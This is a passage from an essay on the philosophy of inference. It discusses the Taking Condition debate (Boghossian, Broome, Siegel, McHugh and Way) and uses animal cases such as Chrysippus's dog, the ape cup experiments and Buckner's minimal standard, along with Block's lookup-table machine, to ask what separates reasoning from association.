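4. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but still not Z. So Achilles asks him to accept D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D as well, and they go on like this for months. He accepts every premise but never draws the conclusion, and adding premises doesn't change that. Likewise, if the woman's view that rain supports wet streets were a third premise, she would need a further view about whether all three supported her conclusion, then another about all four, and she would never reach the conclusion.

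Boghossian considered keeping the extra belief in the background, where it would help produce the conclusion without being a premise. But a premise is presumably a belief that the conclusion rests on, and that relation is what he was trying to explain. He also worried that children might be unable to form the extra belief. Luke, playing hide-and-seek, sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks that Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, but he may have no concept of a premise or of one belief justifying another.

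Perhaps, then, the thinker follows a rule. This would explain why someone who can draw the conclusion about wet streets can also infer that a Malament–Hogarth space-time lacks a Cauchy surface, given that all of them do, without knowing what such space-times are. But Boghossian saw a regress here too. Suppose a woman follows the rule of answering every email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. On the natural account, she understands the rule, notices that such an email has arrived, and infers that she must answer it now. If following a rule requires inferring, and inferring requires following a rule, nobody could start doing either. In 2012 he was inclined to think that following a rule of inference is a basic fact about us that we cannot analyse further.

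Boghossian had become more hopeful by 2018, when he published *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*. He now thought that a person need not infer that her premises support her conclusion, because it can simply strike her that they do. This impression can lead her to the conclusion without another inference, much as a tennis player's intentions guide her strokes. The player intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right, and doesn't have to work out each time what that requires. Boghossian held that in quick, everyday inferences the thinker takes her premises to support her conclusion only tacitly, the way someone who has used a phone for a year still knows the steps for unlocking it.

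The tennis player example is a good reply to the regress, but a risky one for Boghossian. If an intention can guide a stroke without an intervening inference, perhaps a rule can guide a thought without the thinker having any view about whether the premises support the conclusion. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, reports a further objection from the philosopher Eric Marcus. If an inference needs a state of mind to justify it, that state needs justification too, whether we call it a belief or an impression.

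### Rules without a further belief

The philosopher John Broome holds that a person reasons when she follows a rule to construct the content of a new attitude from the contents of her beliefs or other attitudes. In his comments on Boghossian's paper, Broome (2012) agreed that an explanation of reasoning must eventually reach some rule-following that involves neither reasoning nor a belief about how one should act. He explains this basic rule-following as a disposition. The person tends to move from premises of one kind to a conclusion of another, and the conclusion tends to seem right to her, in a sense that lets her check it by repeating the process.

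Boghossian objected that we are disposed to make certain inferences *because* we follow a rule, and that a disposition cannot explain itself. The objection has less force if the disposition has a single inner cause, as Davies required for tacit knowledge. That cause could explain why someone draws the right conclusion about both the streets and the space-times.

McHugh and Way (2017), in *What is Reasoning?*, object that Broome's account of reasoning is too broad. Broome thinks that someone would be reasoning, though very oddly, if she followed a rule that took her from the beliefs that it is raining, and that if it is raining the snow will melt, to the belief that she hears trumpets. McHugh and Way reply that she might follow this rule while knowing that the weather has nothing to do with trumpets. They also imagine a man who is so afraid of spiders that he follows a rule of dropping any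 thought that one is nearby, to avoid panic. He isn't reasoning that there is no spider. A rule can take little effort to follow, be useful, and operate on a person's thoughts without being a rule of reasoning.

They propose that reasoning has a built-in aim, to arrive at fitting attitudes, and that this aim sets the standard for reasoning well. For beliefs, fitting presumably means being true, or something close to it. The man who fears spiders wants to stay calm rather than to arrive at fitting attitudes, so his rule fails the test.

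### Inferring without knowing why

Siegel denies that a person who infers must be able to become aware of what she is responding to. In her example, a customer in a post office queue is struck by the thought that the clerk is kind. The clerk's tone of voice, facial expressions and way of handling packages all contributed to this thought, but the customer could not say that they did. Siegel counts the thought as an inference because it can be well or badly founded. If the clerk handled packages carefully only out of a habit learned in training, her care would be poor evidence of kindness, and the customer's opinion would be worse for relying on it.

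A defender of the Taking Condition might say that the customer at least takes something about the clerk to be a sign of kindness. Siegel answers that the customer responds to a particular voice and manner, and that this response causes her vague sense that there is some good reason, not the other way round. The defender could say instead that the customer takes that particular voice and manner to be signs of kindness but can never become aware of doing so. But it is hard to see what this would add to the fact that she responds to them.

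Asking people for their reasons doesn't avoid the problem either. Boghossian rejected the suggestion that a premise is someone's reason if she would cite it when asked, because what she would say afterwards cannot make it true that the premise moved her at the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken report that it had carried the one shows how much a later explanation can differ from the process it is meant to explain.

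In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) respond to arguments for the condition. They agree that it would be odd to infer from your horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no guide to such things. But this shows only that you must not reject the idea that your premises support your conclusion, which is compatible with having no opinion about it. They compare this with the oddness of believing something while thinking that there is no reason to believe it. If every belief required another belief that there was a reason for it, nobody could believe anything without having infinitely many beliefs. McHugh and Way accept that someone who infers *treats* her premises as supporting her conclusion. In the same way, a person who walks onto a frozen pond treats the ice as thick enough, even if she has no thoughts about its thickness.

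Wright (2012) also recommends dropping the condition, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge we think we get by inference. They seem to have the stronger argument, at least about everyday inferences like Luke's. But without the condition, they need another account of what distinguishes the post office case from the lightbulb case. Siegel offers contrasts instead of a definition, and doubts that anyone can explain responding to evidence in other psychological terms.

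Melis looks for a middle position based on feelings. Psychologists have trained people and animals to indicate whether a pattern on a screen is dense or sparse, with a reward for a right answer and a delay for a wrong one. When the researchers added a button for skipping the question, subjects mostly used it in borderline cases. Melis suggests that the subjects feel unsure without thinking about their own thinking, and that a similar feeling, of rightness, may nudge a person or an animal towards a conclusion.

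Feelings of rightness are unreliable guides to logic. Many people feel satisfied with this argument: if wood is less dense than water, it floats; wood floats; therefore, it is less dense than water. The deduction is invalid, though its conclusion may be a reasonable guess at why wood floats. A more serious problem is that people also have feelings of rightness about their memories and what they see, so the feeling cannot be what makes a step an inference, though it may help to guide one.

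### Chrysippus's dog

These accounts disagree about an old example. According to Sextus Empiricus, the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus described a hunting dog that tracks its prey to a place where the path divides into three. The dog sniffs the first two paths, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing. Sextus, a sceptic, used the story against the Stoics, who denied that animals have reason. The example was still debated in 1615, when John Preston argued at Cambridge that dogs use logic. In Preston's version, which Aberdein quotes, there are only two paths. The hound has one premise in mind, that the hare went one way or the other. It "smells out the minor [premise] with his nose" and follows the conclusion with its mouth open.

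The dog's thinking can be read as a disjunctive syllogism: the hare took A, B or C; it did not take A; it did not take B; so it took C. For this to be reasoning on Boghossian's account, the dog would have to take the first three thoughts to support the last, while on Broome's it would have to follow a rule for thoughts of this form. A dog that had such a rule should be able to use it elsewhere, for instance to find a toy under one of three blankets. Siegel would require only that the dog respond to its information in the way distinctive of inference.

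Rescorla (2009), in *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition*, drew on robotics to argue that we can explain the dog equally well without logic. It might have a mental map of the paths and revise its estimate of where the hare went. Suppose that it starts by treating the three paths as equally likely, and that one time in ten it misses a scent that is there. After two fruitless sniffs, the probability that the hare took the third path is

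1 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 1) = 0.83

The other two paths have a probability of about 0.08 each. The dog runs down the third path because the hare is very likely to be there. It never rules anything out, so it needs nothing in its head that means "or" or "not". Rescorla still calls this reasoning. He disputes the claim that the dog's behaviour shows that it uses deductive logic.

A third possibility is that the dog does neither, but has learned on earlier hunts that when two paths have no scent, running on usually leads to the hare. We can't tell from the story alone which reading is right, but some variations on it would help.

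| | Logic | Map and probabilities | Habit of running on after two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path divides into four | Sniffs three paths, then runs down the fourth | Sniffs until one path is much likelier than the rest, probably after three | Sniffs two paths, then runs down the third |
| The wind has weakened the scent | Runs down the third path if it is convinced that the hare took neither of the others | Is more likely to sniff the third path as well | Runs down the third path |

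If the wind made the dog miss half of all scents, two failures would raise the probability of the third path only to 0.5, and another sniff would be worthwhile. But the dog's hesitation would not prove that it was estimating probabilities. As Melis points out, someone can reason deductively from premises she is unsure of, and she will then be unsure of the conclusion too.

In 2001, John Watson and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembled the story. They carried a container holding an attractive object behind three screens, then showed that the object had gone from the container. A searcher reasoning by exclusion should become more confident about the next screen after each empty one. The 24 children in the study, who were four to six years old, tended to speed up as they went to check the third screen. The 19 dogs slowed down, as animals do when a habit stops being rewarded. Discouragement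 might slow a reasoning dog too, but the result counts against both of the more flattering readings, since on either one, ruling out two screens should raise the dog's expectations of the third. The result does not show how dogs follow a scent, which they do far better than they keep track of containers by sight.

### Apes and the empty cup

Apes did better in a 2004 study by the psychologist Josep Call, who tested 12 chimpanzees, 8 gorillas, 6 orangutans and 4 bonobos. He hid food in one of two cups, then gave the ape a clue by letting it look into a cup or shaking one. As a group, the apes tended to choose the right cup even when the clue concerned only the empty one. The shaking version is more impressive because the ape had to work out from the silence that the shaken cup was empty, and from this that the food was in the other. Nine of the 30 apes individually beat chance with both visual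 and sound clues. Control tests indicated that the apes were not simply attracted to noisy cups and had not learned the meaning of the sounds during the study.

One objection is that the apes may have followed the heuristic "avoid the empty cup". With only two cups, an ape can find the food this way without thinking about where it is. According to Melis, this explanation has lost support because animals also succeed in versions of the task where they never see an empty cup and have to keep track of which reward is where.

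Susan Carey and colleagues raised a subtler doubt. An ape might guess that the food is in the left cup, see that the cup is empty, and try the right cup because it is the only other place to look. It would never have thought that the food must be in one cup or the other, and it would not be certain of finding anything.

In 2023, Engelmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees with this doubt in mind. With two cups, the chimpanzees chose correctly in 95 per cent of trials, and 14 of the 16 animals were well above chance. The researchers then used three cups and hid two pieces of apple, one behind a screen covering cup A and the other behind a screen covering both B and C. A was certain to contain apple, while B and C each had an even chance. The chimpanzees chose A only 51 per cent of the time. At that rate, they would have found apple in about 75 per cent of trials, compared with 67 per cent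 for choosing at random and 100 per cent for always choosing A.

This made Engelmann and colleagues doubt whether chimpanzees solve even the two-cup task by logic. Melis objects that the harder task also requires chimpanzees to compare probabilities, which apes find difficult even when the choice is between a sure thing and an even chance. He adds that people who fail a university logic test may still manage simple deductions, and that a few of the chimpanzees chose A about 75 per cent of the time. He also questions setting chance at 50 per cent when there were three cups.

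These are fair points, but guessing would explain both results. A chimpanzee that guessed which of B and C held the second piece, and treated its guess as a fact, would see two equally good cups and choose A half the time. With two cups, it would guess, then switch when it saw that the cup it had guessed was empty. Even so, a chimpanzee that gives up a guess on seeing an empty cup is responding to evidence, so it may be inferring without deducing anything.

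### Buckner's minimal standard

In *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds* (online 2017, print 2019), Cameron Buckner tried to identify the least an animal needs to infer rationally. He started from the idea that many practical inferences are judgements about what kind of situation one is in. An animal can make such a judgement by noticing how closely the present case resembles others it has learned about. On his account, this is rational if the perceived resemblance explains the animal's decision, the features it compares actually correlate with what matters in its surroundings, and it has some control over its judgements, for example by holding back when the resemblance is weak. Kever, in *UH Philosopher Recognized for Work on Animals and Rational Thought*, reports that Buckner found such "executive control" in a wide range of species.

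In one of his examples, Maasai men sometimes kill elephants that compete with their cattle for grazing, while Kamba men, and the women and children of both groups, pose no threat. An elephant that retreats from Maasai men but not the others has picked out features that matter. In another example, lions usually leave giraffes alone because a giraffe's kick can crush a lion's skull, but lions in one reserve have reportedly learned that giraffes can get stuck in a sandy river bed.

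A heuristic can meet this standard. An elephant that judges a man by his voice ignores nearly everything else about him, but it judges quickly and is usually right. If it can also wait and listen again when it is unsure, it is both using a rule of thumb and drawing an inference. An ant that measures every crack in the same fixed way probably lacks the control that the standard requires. A fielder who runs so that the tangent of his gaze angle rises steadily has plenty of control over his running, but the rule doesn't lead him to judge what kind of situation he is in.

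This account relies heavily on the requirement of control, because resemblance alone doesn't distinguish reasoning from association. A pigeon that has learned to peck at a green light will also peck at a slightly yellower one, and psychologists explain this as association based on resemblance. The blog post *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* accepts that there is no sharp line, and places transitions between thoughts on a continuum from mere causation to conscious inference in words. That is plausible, but we still need to know what puts the elephant further along the continuum than the pigeon.

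### A machine that answers from a list

Observing more behaviour could not settle whether something is reasoning. Ned Block argued this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), using the conversation machine that Dennett's critics bring up. Its programmers list every possible conversation of, say, an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When she answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and it repeats this search after each new reply. Block's argument requires only that such a list be possible. The machine would talk as sensibly as a person for the whole hour, but he thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, because the programmers had done the thinking.

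Block allowed that a reasoner's inner processes could be intelligent even if they were quite unlike ours. So we need to know which differences between the machine and a person matter.

One obvious difference between a person and the machine is that the person reuses the same abilities. The woman who works out that the streets are wet can apply the same pattern to space-times, whereas the machine has a separate entry for each conversation. But reuse is not sufficient for reasoning, because mere associations can also be reused. As Siegel notes, someone who associates salt with pepper may think of pepper after any thought about salt, whether it concerns soup, crisps or icy roads.

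Sensitivity to reasons comes closer to what makes a process reasoning. Melis adapts an example from the philosopher Errol Lord in which Sam believes that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. The two teams were playing each other, so her belief supports the conclusion. It also produced the conclusion, but the support made no difference to her, because she detests Real Madrid and would have concluded the same from almost anything. A better reasoner would not have drawn the conclusion without that support, and would abandon the conclusion on learning that Barcelona had played someone else. Block's machine would print a suitable retraction at that point, but it would do so by looking up a longer conversation, and nothing that led to its first remark would have changed.

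A reasoner also has to be able to correct its mistakes, which takes more than having the right information. In an experiment that Siegel describes, people in virtual reality picked tall yellow blocks off a conveyor belt and put them to one side. Sometimes a block shrank after they had picked it up. Many people kept looking straight at the shrunken block and still put it with the tall ones.

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith finds a similar contrast in animals. A frog will swallow one lead pellet after another if someone rolls them past it. A nesting piping plover fakes a broken wing to lure predators away, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it has learned that the animal is harmless. Kornblith calls the plover's behaviour reasoning because what the bird remembers changes how it responds to what it sees.

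Boghossian disagrees. He points out that the content of a thought can also affect what comes next in mere association, as in his example of the depressive. He also restricts inference to thinking for which we can hold the thinker responsible, which excludes animals, the visual system and machines. But whether a plover reached a conclusion on the basis of evidence is a separate question from whether we should blame it for jumping to one. Boghossian says he is picking out the notion of inference that matters for judging how well people manage their beliefs, so someone who wants to know what goes on in a plover can reasonably use a different one.

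One can also test sensitivity to reasons without settling whom to blame. A woman who sniffs the milk and finds nothing wrong will normally conclude that it is fresh. If she then remembers that she has a heavy cold, she should stop trusting that conclusion, although the milk smells just as it did before. To try something similar with Chrysippus's dog, one could let it learn that aniseed hides the smell of a hare, then scatter aniseed over the first two paths. Finding no scent on those paths would then be no evidence that the hare had gone another way. A dog that merely runs on after two failures would still run down the third path, whereas one that had been relying on its sense of smell should stop and sniff.
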